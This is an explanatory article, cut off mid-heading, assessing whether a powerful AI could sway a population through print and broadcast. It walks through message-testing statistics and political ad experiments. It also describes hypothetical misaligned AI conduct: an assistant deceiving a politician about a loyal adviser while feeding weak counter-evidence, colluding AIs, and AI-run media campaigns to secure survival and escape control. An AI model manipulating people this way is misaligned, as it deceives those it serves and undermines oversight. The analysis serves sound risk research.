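# Whether a powerful AI could sway a population through mass printing and broadcasting

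## The claim and the steps it depends on

Mass persuasion by artificial intelligence is a hypothetical scenario in which a powerful AI system gains access to printing presses, radio and television and uses them to change what a population believes. The system writes many message variants, which differ in wording, argument, speaker or images. It tests them on samples of the public, then prints and broadcasts the ones that shifted opinion most. It can measure the result and repeat the process. Proponents often add that people think less independently than they suppose, so most would mistake the new opinion for their own and would not resist it.

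Leaflets, articles and broadcasts are static messages, which give everyone the same content and can't respond to objections. Much recent research on AI persuasion is about conversation instead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported a study in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans across 18,978 conversations, but a chatbot can find out what one listener doubts and reply to it, while the writer of a mass message has to guess.

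### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of the chapter by a reading group on the forum LessWrong, social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it favoured. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For persuasion, that would mean outdoing every political party, advertiser, church and newspaper together. An AI could fall far short of that and still be a better propagandist than any living person.

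Several members of the reading group had doubts. One could not imagine what social manipulation at that level would look like. Others offered demagogues, schemers from novels and the stage performer Derren Brown as examples, and someone replied that Brown does magic tricks. Another member said the Soviet Union had tried social manipulation for a long time and achieved "pretty much nothing", while an opponent held that it had planted destructive ideas in Western culture. Neither gave evidence, and the results of one state's propaganda would be hard to interpret either way.

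The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book the group discussed, attacked the premise behind all six superpowers that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The claim about persuasion depends on this premise, because if the best possible leaflet moves its readers only a little further than a competent one, extra intelligence adds little persuasive power.

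The physicist Max Tegmark told the scenario as fiction in the prelude to his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which also appeared in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. It follows the Omega Team, a group within a company that is trying to build general artificial intelligence. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, the team uses its AI, Prometheus, to build an entertainment empire, grow immensely rich and reshape the world's political order through changes in the news media. Of the early versions, this one is closest to the scenario of mass printing and broadcasting, although people direct the AI in it and it does not act for itself.

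Later versions of the claim don't require superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The reasoning behind such forecasts is that persuasion is unusually easy to train, because an AI can show someone a message, ask for their opinion, and adjust within minutes. There is also money to fund this training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts yearly spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars and on digital advertising at hundreds of billions. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars would pay for five million hours of participants' time, or 30 million ten-minute sessions.

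The training signal is the weak point, because what people tell an interviewer right after a message may differ from what they believe a month later, and a system trained on those immediate answers may learn little about lasting beliefs. Defences may also improve alongside the tools, in which case public reasoning would get somewhat worse, but there would be no mass conversion. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, replies in effect that a small advantage is enough for an operator with sufficient reach, and notes that AI companies already have access to almost a billion people through their chat products.

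The boldest argument comes from the LessWrong post *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, which claims that any naturally evolved mind has flaws an attacker could exploit, as software does. According to the post, a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that gives more trials to whatever has scored best so far, "will keep trying until it finds something that works". This is a reason to think a weakness exists somewhere, but not that it is large or that a newspaper could exploit it, since the post is about social media feeds with access to each user's scrolling, face and heart rate. The post also claims that manipulation grows ten times more effective every four years, but gives no measurement to support this.

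One commenter thought the post assumed more than was necessary. He argued that demagogues already have the techniques: simple language, endless repetition, emotional triggers, and groups of followers who punish each other for falling out of line. He said Benito Mussolini used them through the mass media a century ago. If the commenter is right, an AI would add only lower cost and wider scale. The record of past propaganda would then be a fair guide to what an AI could do, whereas it would be a poor guide if the post is right.

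*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a later post that cites events of January 2026, describes persuasion that does not rely on clever messages or a sales pitch. (A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend.) In the post's example, an AI assistant has given a politician excellent advice for a long time, including one warning that the politician ignored at a cost of 40 million dollars. The assistant then falsely suggests that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. Staff memos, a think-tank report and letters from constituents all seem to agree, because the same AI influenced each of them. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the assistant supplies the weakest it can find.

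The claim depends on trust and control of information, and both have counterparts in broadcasting. A station that had reported accurately for years could use the trust it had earned to get one false story believed. According to the post, such an AI would probably talk most people into something "slightly crazy", but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The post assumes a pessimistic case in which different AIs collude or are badly placed to expose one another.

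### Two claims that can come apart

The persuasion-transformed-world post makes two claims, either of which could be true while the other is false. The first is that testing finds messages with large effects. The second is that people overestimate their independence and so do not resist, which combines a claim about self-knowledge with an inference from it. On self-knowledge, the post says that most people regard social media influence as something that happens to others.

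If testing does find powerful messages, they might work even on people with a perfectly accurate view of themselves. A shopper can know that advertisements affect her and still buy the advertised soap, and a voter can change his mind because a tested leaflet contained the best argument he had ever read.

Even if people overestimate their independence, and may have taken most of their opinions from family, friends and party while believing that they worked them out alone, it does not follow that a broadcaster could easily sway them. Dependence on their own group can lead people to reject a stranger's message, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that people often resist new political or ethical beliefs even when they cannot think of a counterargument. There is also an evolutionary argument for expecting such resistance, since ancestors whom strangers could easily manipulate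 would have fared badly. The claim therefore needs separate evidence that people who overestimate their independence are easy to sway.

### The chain from the press to the public

For the whole scenario to come true, a good deal has to happen besides the writing of a strong message.

1. Access to media. The operator must own, buy, command or infiltrate presses and stations, and keep them once people notice what they carry.
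2. Testing. The trial audience must resemble the real one, and the trials must be large enough to tell a better variant from a lucky one.
3. Effect on one person. The chosen message must change the opinion of someone who reads or hears it.
4. Spread between people. Those who accept the message must repeat it to others, or at least not be talked out of it.
5. Absence of rival voices. Competing messages must be missing, weak or easy to dismiss.
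6. Lasting change. The new opinion must survive until it matters.
7. Action. People must vote, pay, enlist or obey differently because of it.

Swaying a population requires access, an effect on individuals, persistence and action. If any of these is missing entirely, the attempt fails. Testing, spread and silence from rivals work more like multipliers, changing the size of the effect. A regime that has never tested a leaflet may still sway the public by closing every other newspaper, and even a very persuasive message may achieve little if opponents answer it the same evening.

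Testing is also of limited use for the other steps. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists four factors that the psychologist Hovland and his colleagues found to matter in persuasion: the speaker, the content of the message, the audience's existing dispositions, and how long the response lasts. An operator can vary the content at will and the speaker to some extent, but has to take the audience's dispositions as they are. Hovland's group also distinguished opinions, the answers people usually give to a specific question, from attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Burtell and Woodside think attitudes are more closely tied to behavior, but a survey taken minutes after a broadcast mostly measures opinions.

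People may respond to a message by doing something its writer didn't intend. Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win Americans for socialism, but his readers demanded safer food. Burtell and Woodside tell the story as a warning against overestimating anyone's control over an idea's effects. Tests would detect this problem only if they measured what people went on to do.

### Who operates the system

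Governments, parties and companies have already largely solved the access problem. A state may own the national broadcaster, and a party can buy airtime. Burtell and Woodside put political advertising in the run-up to the 2020 American election at more than 14 billion dollars. AI lets these users cheaply produce variants of a message and obtain people's reactions to them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that only a few actors have the skill and resources to build the most advanced systems, that these few could spread the narratives they prefer, and that AI censorship could centralise control of information further. The same operator would then be able to both broadcast its own message and silence rivals.

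An AI with its own aims would start without control of any presses or broadcasters. To gain it, the AI would have to earn money, break into systems or recruit human allies, which is one reason Bostrom's list puts social manipulation beside hacking and economic productivity. It could also lose access suddenly if it were discovered. When the LessWrong reading group considered an AI that gained a huge share of the world's wealth by trading, one member predicted that governments would close the stock markets rather than tolerate it. Governments might also shut down a television network that viewers knew an AI controlled.

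Such an AI might not need to sway the public at all. *AI Deception* (2023) lists AI-led media campaigns among the forms of "soft power" that an autonomous system could use to secure its survival and resources. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also foresees attempts to sway elections through social media, gives the example of an AI that offers a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) likewise holds that manipulating a few key individuals could be enough to cause a catastrophe. When one person makes the decision, persuading that person is more direct than persuading millions. Private approaches are also risky, though, because a target who refuses may reveal part of the plan. A broadcast's message is already public, so its operator only has to hide the purpose.

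### Persuasion and manipulation

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. They leave out intent to include cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google never meant it to convince him of that. This broad definition suits experiments that measure whether opinions changed but not how.

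Two narrower terms, persuasion and manipulation, help in judging the scenario. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their judgement. A leaflet that sets out the cost of a new tax, with its sources, is persuasion. Sending newspapers thousands of letters from invented citizens to make a fringe view look popular is manipulation, and Burtell and Woodside expect automation to make such impersonation much cheaper. Selective truth is harder to classify. The misaligned-AI post suggests that an AI might rely less on outright lies than on highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but readers cannot inspect evidence they never see, and a selection designed to mislead them is a deception.

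Trial and selection gives the same score to a variant that wins through a sound argument and one that wins through a false alarm. An operator who wanted only honest persuasion would therefore have to rule out the dishonest variants before testing began.

### How researchers measure an effect

To know what a message did, a researcher needs to know what its audience would have thought without it. Comparing a channel's viewers with everyone else does not reveal this, because people choose channels that suit them. Comparing viewers before and after a broadcast does not either, because other events move opinion in the meantime. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the message, and the people who do not receive it form the control group. Apart from the message, the two groups then differ only by luck. The persuasion effect is a subtraction:

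effect = average opinion in the message group − average opinion in the control group

Researchers report a message's effect in two units, points on the rating scale and standard deviations. Suppose people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, and the control group averages 50 while the message group averages 53. The effect is 3 points. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average, is 25 points, the same effect is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 standard deviations. On a question where people agree more closely and the standard deviation is 15, a 3-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. A larger figure in standard deviations may therefore reflect a narrower spread of opinion rather than a larger change in opinion.

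The average also doesn't show who moved. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved 3 points, or that one person in ten moved 30 and the rest didn't move at all. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator who needs voters to change sides. Even with 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, chance alone typically pushes the measured effect about 1.1 points up or down. An effect of 3 points can be distinguished from chance at that sample size, but a half-point advantage of one variant over another can't.

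## How many versions of a message are tested and the best one chosen

A small test can help an operator choose among message variants better than guessing would, even if it can't distinguish a half-point lead from luck. How much it helps depends on how many variants and people it includes and how much the variants really differ in effectiveness.

The operator writes different versions of a message, randomly assigns people to them, measures everyone's opinion in the same way and keeps the version with the best average. The operator then writes new versions based on the winner and repeats the test. A single round with only two versions is an A/B test, which online companies routinely use to compare two versions of a page.

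Advertisers tested different versions of a message long before computers. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), Claude Hopkins described coupons keyed to show which advertisement had brought in each reply. Where coupons were impractical, advertisers tried different plans in different towns and compared sales. He mentions a magazine that might try 25 letters on 1,000 people each before mailing five million copies of the best. "Now we let the thousands decide what the millions will do," he wrote. One food advertiser tried more than fifty plans in five years, and the last and best cut the cost of selling by 75 per cent.

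Hopkins also believed that averages from small trials always hold, but luck can distort them. Suppose all 25 letters were equally good and 2 per cent of recipients replied to each. A thousand copies of a letter would bring about 20 replies on average, but by luck alone the most successful of the 25 would bring about 29. The publisher would then expect 45 per cent more replies from his five million letters than he would get. Some of the differences Hopkins described were much too large to be luck. One mail-order seller paid 14.20 dollars per reply with one advertisement and 41 cents with another. Testing is very useful when variants differ that much, but the ranking of nearly equal variants is mostly luck.

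### How much the chosen variant gains

Call the number of variants K and the number of people who see each one n. The true effects of the variants scatter around their average with a standard deviation of τ points. Individual answers scatter with a standard deviation of σ points, so the average of n answers has a random error of about σ/√n. Each measured effect is a true effect plus such an error, and measured effects therefore scatter more widely than true ones:

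spread of measured effects = √(τ² + σ²/n)

The winner is the variant with the highest of K such measurements. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest is on average e(K) standard deviations above the mean, where e(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This number grows slowly, from about 1.5 for ten draws to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for ten thousand. The measurements have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²/n), so the winner's apparent lead over the average variant is on average e(K) × √(τ² + σ²/n).

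Part of that lead is luck. On average the real part is the fraction of the measured variance that comes from true differences, τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, use the same fraction in a model of product tests at Netflix, where it pulls each measured effect back towards the average of past experiments. Multiplying the apparent lead by this fraction gives the true gain:

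expected gain = e(K) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/n)

If τ is 1 point and σ is 25 points, testing each variant on 1,000 people makes σ²/n equal to 0.625 and the spread of measured effects √1.625, or about 1.27 points. With 100 variants, the top scorer has an apparent lead of 2.5 × 1.27, or about 3.2 points, but a true gain of 2.5 ÷ 1.27, or about 2.0 points. Other ways of dividing people among variants give very different results.

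| Variants | People per variant | People in total | Lead the test shows | True gain over the average variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 8.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 31 points | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |

With 100,000 people, the best number of variants is around 70, and anything from 50 to 100 does almost as well. An AI that can write 10,000 leaflets in an afternoon gets no benefit from the extra 9,900 unless it can also find millions more people to read them, or a simulated audience accurate enough to replace them. Sudijono and colleagues likewise treat people as the limited resource, even in a calculation with a pool of 250 million. Because e(K) grows slowly, even with perfect measurement 10,000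 variants would gain 3.9 points and a million would gain 4.9.

The result is most sensitive to τ, the spread of the variants' true effects. If τ is half a point instead of one, the gain from testing a hundred variants on 100,000 people falls from 2.0 points to about 0.7, because the true differences are smaller but the noise is the same. Ten thousand paraphrases of one argument would probably have a small τ. Variants that use different arguments, speakers and images should have a larger one, though some would also do worse than average.

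The formula assumes that the variants' effects are independent draws from a normal distribution, that all variants are tested on equal samples, and that they share one control group. Sharing the control group doesn't distort the ranking, because any luck in it shifts every variant's measured effect by the same amount. The formula gives the gain over the average variant, so the best variant can still backfire. If testing a hundred leaflets gains about 2 points, the best one moves readers by about 4 points when the average moves them by 2, but still puts them off by about 1 point when the average puts them off by 3.

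The most doubtful assumption is that effects are normally distributed. If the distribution has fat tails instead, extreme values are far more common, and most of the benefit of testing may come from a few exceptional variants. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises earlier work that advises firms in that case to test many ideas on small samples rather than run a few large tests. Sudijono and colleagues describe the opposite advice for thin tails and a small pool of people, which is to put everyone into a single test. Both results concern firms that can adopt every idea that passes. A broadcaster usually wants only one message, but the reason for testing many variants still applies.

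The argument that an algorithm will keep trying until it finds something that works depends on a few messages being far more persuasive than the rest. Suppose one leaflet in 10,000 moved people 20 points more than the average leaflet. A first round that tested each leaflet on ten people would be too noisy to identify it, but it would have a slightly better than even chance of ranking in the top hundred. If it did, a second round that tested each of those hundred on 1,000 people would almost certainly identify it. The two rounds would take 200,000 people in total. An operator able to run a large survey programme could therefore probably find such a message if one existed, but it is doubtful that any do.

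Repeating the loop adds less each time if the new variants resemble the old winner. Suppose the second round tests a hundred rewrites of the winner that are on average as good as the original and have a spread of half a point. With the same number of people, that round adds about 0.7 points to the first round's 2.0. Rewrites of an unusually good leaflet may well be worse than the original on average, in which case the second round adds even less, or nothing. Sudijono and colleagues regard an average effect of zero or below as realistic for mature testing programmes, which have already made the easy improvements.

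### The winner's curse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people tend to run together. The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus its own true effect. The global winner's curse is the measured score minus the true effect of the variant that was really best. Regret is what the operator loses by deploying the winner when another variant was better. The three are linked by an identity:

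selective curse − global curse = regret

In the example with a hundred variants, each tested on 1,000 people, the winner appears to lead by 3.2 points but truly leads by 2.0, so the operator overestimates it by 1.2 points (the selective curse). The best variant truly leads by 2.5 on average, so the global curse is 0.7, and the operator gives up only 0.5 points (the regret) by broadcasting the winner instead.

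Choosing the highest-scoring variant works well if the only aim is to pick one. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, no correction did better at reducing regret, the shortfall from the best available variant. Statistical significance is the wrong standard for this choice. Sudijono and colleagues show that when effects are normally distributed around zero, a firm with no switching costs should adopt any change that scores better than the existing version, however narrowly. Even a half-point lead that may well be luck is more likely to reflect a real advantage than a real disadvantage.

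The winner's curse causes harm when someone relies on the inflated score. A government that expects a broadcast to move opinion by 3.2 points may call a referendum that it will lose if the broadcast moves opinion by only 2.0. An operator may also keep an old winner's inflated score as the standard for the next round and reject new messages that are better. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that the bias typically grows with sampling error and with the threshold a result must pass, and shrinks as the true effect grows. Small tests of weak messages therefore exaggerate the winner's effect the most.

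One remedy is to test the winning message again on new people. Another is shrinkage, which multiplies the measured lead by the fraction given above, reducing 3.2 to about 2.0 (3.2 × 0.615). Shrinkage needs a good estimate of τ, which in practice comes from a record of past experiments. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the sample and estimates on another, did best when the variants were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart.

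### Bandits

A test with equal groups keeps showing people the weak variants of a message until the end. A multi-armed bandit shows the better-performing variants to more people as answers come in. It still shows the others to some people, because otherwise a better variant could be dropped after a few unlucky answers.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this with probabilities. For each variant, the algorithm keeps a distribution over the possible success rates, where a success might be a reader who agrees with the message afterwards. It starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives the update rule:

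after a success: Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + 1, β)

after a failure: Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α, β + 1)

For each new person, the algorithm draws one random success rate from each variant's distribution and shows the variant with the highest draw. A variant with seven successes and three failures has the distribution Beta(8, 4), which averages 67 per cent. A variant with one success and one failure has Beta(2, 2), which averages 50 per cent but is much wider, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets another trial. Each variant's share of new people therefore equals the current probability that it is the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which three options receive about 82, 0 and 18 per cent of the trials. An algorithm that always chose the option with the highest average would give every trial to the first.

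Thompson sampling is modestly better than equal allocation at finding the best message, according to simulations by Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green in *Adaptive Experimental Design* (2021). They simulated trials of nine variants on 1,000 people, in ten batches of 100. When one variant had a success rate of 20 per cent and the other eight had 10 per cent, Thompson sampling identified the best one in 96.8 per cent of trials and equal allocation in 90.9 per cent. With a runner-up at 18 per cent, the figures fell to 71.5 and 63.5 per cent. When the best variant had a rate of 11 per cent and the rest had 10, both methods mostly failed, succeeding in 19.3 and 18.0 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. There, Thompson sampling also estimated the best variant's success rate less accurately than equal allocation did.

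The same researchers ran a real trial in June 2018, in which 1,000 people recruited online said whether they would vote for various ballot measures. For a minimum-wage law, they tested ten wordings drawn from real proposals, and the leading one finished with only a 22 per cent probability of being the best. For a "right-to-work" law, which limits the power of unions to require membership or fees, one wording pulled ahead early and finished with a 91 per cent probability. It opened with a guarantee that nobody would lose life, liberty or property without due process, before mentioning unions. The algorithm showed it to 721 people, and about 93 per cent of them were in favour. But the same text presented as a constitutional amendment did just as well among the 82 people who saw it. An overall test could not rule out that wording made no difference in either trial, although Offer-Westort and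 colleagues suspect that such a test is weak when most people have seen one variant.

Bandit algorithms make it harder for the operator to learn from the results afterwards. A variant that starts badly by chance gets few further trials, so its average stays too low, and simple averages from such experiments are biased. An untreated control group also tends to score poorly, so the algorithm assigns few people to it, even though the operator needs it to judge how much the winner achieves. Offer-Westort and colleagues propose a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading variant's group. They also found that most of the gain in precision comes from going from one batch to two, which helps when testing print or television, where a round takes days or months.

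EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* warns that a change in the audience during the trial can also distort the results. Suppose two leaflets are equally good. On the first day each goes to 500 people, and about 20 per cent agree with it. One is slightly ahead by chance, so on the second day the bandit gives it to 900 people and the other to 100. Overnight, a scandal has raised agreement with both to 40 per cent. Overall, the favoured leaflet averages 33 per cent and the other 23, a gap of about ten points even though they are equally good. The remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that the person would see that leaflet on that day. EGAP also suggests assigning some people in every period by a fixed rule, so that the leaflets can be compared fairly within each day.

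Language models make testing harder because they can word every message differently. A bandit needs repeated trials of the same option, so it can't estimate the success rate of a message that only one person sees. Researchers on health messages have dealt with this by having the bandit choose a type of message and the language model write it. In a field trial in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), people accepted these messages more readily than fixed templates chosen by a bandit. They accepted messages about as readily when the language model also chose the type, so the bandit's learning had no detectable benefit for acceptance. The model's messages also differed in length from the templates, which may partly explain why people accepted them more readily.

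### When a whole region hears the same programme

All of this assumes that the operator can give different people different variants. Radio and television usually don't allow that, because everyone in a transmitter's range receives the same programme. The operator instead has to randomly assign variants to whole regions, or to regional editions of a newspaper.

People in one region resemble each other in politics, work and local news, and a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand people from all over the country. The design effect measures the loss:

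design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people measured per region and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. With m = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 101, so 10,000 people in one region give about as much information as 99 independent people. At this ρ, even a million people in the region would give no more information than 100 independent people. With σ = 25, a ρ of 0.01 means that regional averages differ by about 2.5 points for reasons unrelated to the broadcast, and a larger survey measures that difference more precisely but doesn't remove it.

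The operator would need about ten regions per variant to match a test on 1,000 independent people. A country with 200 broadcast regions could then compare about 20 variants. With τ = 1, the expected gain would be 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for a test on 100,000 individuals. The operator could also survey each region before the broadcast and compare the changes. This would remove lasting differences between regions, but not those that arise during the test, such as from a factory closure in one region. Broadcasts also cross regional borders, and people talk to relatives in other regions, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect.

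Time is also a constraint. The American trade magazine Sponsor (1951) told radio and television advertisers to keep everything except the factor being tested the same in all test cities. It said trials usually lasted three to six months, which agencies and independent researchers thought was far too short. At that pace, three rounds of testing would take nine to eighteen months.

Print can avoid the problem of regions with a split run, in which a newspaper or magazine prints two versions of the same issue and sends each to half its circulation. In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, the advertising executive David Ogilvy credited the technique to Richard Stanton. Ogilvy liked to use it to test headlines, offering a free sample at the end of each advertisement and counting the requests. He preferred it to interviews because readers saw the promise in a real advertisement. A split run compared only two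 headlines at a time, so finding the best of a hundred by knockout would take 99 runs, or nearly two years in a weekly paper.

The owner of a press can test different versions of articles as well as advertisements by printing them in different copies of the same issue. *What Kind of Illustration?* reports tests of articles and covers in two American farm papers, mostly from the 1940s to 1960. *Wallaces Farmer* ran an article about corn with and without small photographs of the four farmers it quoted. Among men, 72 per cent read most of the article with the photographs, compared with 54 per cent without them. The same method would work on political news, but readers could discover it by comparing their copies, which would be a bigger problem for an AI hiding its aims than for a company selling feed.

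Split cable made the same kind of testing possible on television. *Case Studies in Advertising* describes BehaviorScan, a system that from the 1980s sent different commercials to matched panels of households in the same town while store scanners recorded what they bought. Neighbours could see different advertisements on the same channel, so one town was enough for an experiment. *How TV-Advertising Works* (Lodish and colleagues, 1995) analysed 389 of these tests, some of which varied the amount of advertising and others its content. *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests* (Hu, Hayati and colleagues) extended the series to 2008. An operator who controlled a cable network with this equipment could test political programmes in the same way, but store scanners would not measure changes in belief.

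### Opinion on the day and lasting belief

The version that wins a test is the one that does best on whatever is measured. If the measure is clicks, the winning headline is the one that makes people curious, and they may click without believing it. The farm papers had a milder version of this problem when they tested two covers, one with a farmer in the foreground and one with his hogs. Among men who had read the issue, the farmer cover scored 97 per cent and the hog cover 90. But the group that received the hog cover contained fewer people who had not read the issue. The better cover therefore depended on whether the editor wanted more attention from people who already read the issue or wanted more people to read it.

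Advertisers have checked some of their survey measures against sales. Haley and Baldinger's *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* describes a project, completed in 1990, that used five pairs of television commercials, with both commercials in a pair advertising the same brand. Split-cable tests had already shown that one commercial in each pair sold 8 to 41 per cent more than the other. The researchers then tested each pair with six survey methods, interviewing 400 to 500 new people per pair and method, to see whether the answers would identify the better seller. The average rating of the brand identified it in 84 per cent of comparisons, and the share of viewers who could recall the brand when told only the type of product identified it in 87 per cent. At a stricter statistical standard, the average rating identified the better seller only 37 per cent of the time.

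These results are encouraging for an operator who tests messages by survey, but they are weaker than they look. The project left out pairs of commercials that sold about equally well, which are the hardest to rank. It also tried more than thirty measures on only five pairs, so the winner's curse exaggerates the accuracy of the best measures too. The commercials were for familiar groceries and toiletries. Someone who likes a shampoo commercial can cheaply buy the shampoo that week, but someone who agrees with a political broadcast may be drawn back to their earlier opinion by friends, party and old convictions before the change matters.

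The formula also extends to effects a month later. Let r be the correlation, across variants, between the effect on the day and the effect a month later, and let τ′ be the spread of the later effects. If both effects are normally distributed, the winning variant's expected gain a month later is its true gain on the day multiplied by r × τ′/τ. With r = 0.5 and τ′ = 0.5 points, a gain of 2.0 points on the day from testing a hundred variants falls to 0.5 points a month later. If the messages that work best on the day tend to do worst later, r is negative, and the winning variant can be expected to do worse a month later than one chosen at random. That could happen with false alarms, which frighten people at once and discredit the station when nothing comes of them.

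Measuring opinion after a month avoids this error, but it makes each round a month longer and some participants drop out before it ends, which is a reason to use quick ratings instead. In the field study of health messages in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), the bandit learned from people's ratings of how helpful each message was, on a scale of 1 to 5. But people can like a message without acting on it.

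People who know or guess that the government is running a survey may give the answer they think it wants, particularly where the wrong answer is dangerous. The version of the message that makes the desired answer most obvious would then score highest, whether or not anyone believed it. That might be enough for a ruler who needs only outward obedience, but an operator who wants people to hold the belief in private would be selecting for the wrong thing, and more interviews of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

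## What message testing has gained on real and simulated audiences

The gain from testing depends most on τ, the spread of the variants' true effects. Two large sets of experiments have estimated τ for American political advertisements. Professionals made these advertisements for real campaigns, so the estimates apply to choosing among competent messages.

### Political advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign while it was under way. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 people, who were randomly assigned to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Across 59 experiments and 34,000 people, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point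 scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a change that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Coppock and colleagues estimated τ at 2 percentage points for voting intentions, but chance alone could have produced the variation they saw, and their weekly samples were too small to tell whether it had. They did not calculate what testing would gain, but they concluded that effectiveness does not vary greatly between advertisements or between people.

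A single score can greatly overstate an advertisement's effect. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that the highest weekly estimate for candidate ratings was 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. Yet the estimated spread of true effects was only 0.07, which suggests that very few advertisements had a true effect above 0.2.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used much more data. It analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable around the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It included every candidate advertisement test on the platform, so campaigns could not leave out their failures. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The control group watched a public service announcement, such as one about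 smoking, and everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate.

The table gives their estimates for voting intentions, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. "Downballot" races are those below the presidency. The last column applies the selection formula to 100 such advertisements, each tested on 1,000 people, again with σ at 25 points.

| Election | Average effect | Spread of true effects (τ) | Gain from testing 100 advertisements |
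|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.42 | 3.1 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.3 |

In 2018, choosing the advertisement that tested best would have more than doubled the effect of an average one. In the 2020 presidential race, it would have raised the effect from 0.8 points to about 1.2, and only to about 1.5 even with a million test respondents. Voters in 2020 presumably already had firm opinions of Donald Trump, whereas many in 2018 knew little about the candidates for Congress. If that explains the difference, an operator can expect testing to help most on subjects that people haven't made up their minds about.

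Real campaigns test much less than this. The experiments in the archive compared an average of about four advertisements each, and those in the presidential race showed each advertisement to about 700 people. By the same formula, a test of that size gains about 0.1 points.

Small gains can still be worth paying for. In all three sets of races, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was roughly half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average wins about 50 per cent more votes for the same airtime. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays 200 dollars in advertising for each extra vote, and found that it should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. Testing adds 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that untested advertising would win with a million dollars, and 15,197 to the 25,000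 it would win with five million. The larger campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford better tests, so testing favours whoever already has the most reach.

In the simulation, each advertisement costs 15,000 dollars to produce and each respondent costs 2.50 dollars. AI could remove most of the production cost but not the cost of respondents. The simulation also assumes that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the real campaign. Effects shrink by a factor of about 100, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of whether the shrinkage is proportional. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells message tests.

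Neither set of experiments found any sign of the rare, hugely persuasive message that would make an endless search worthwhile. But 617 advertisements would probably not include a message that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, and nobody produced those advertisements through that kind of search.

### Whether winning features carry over

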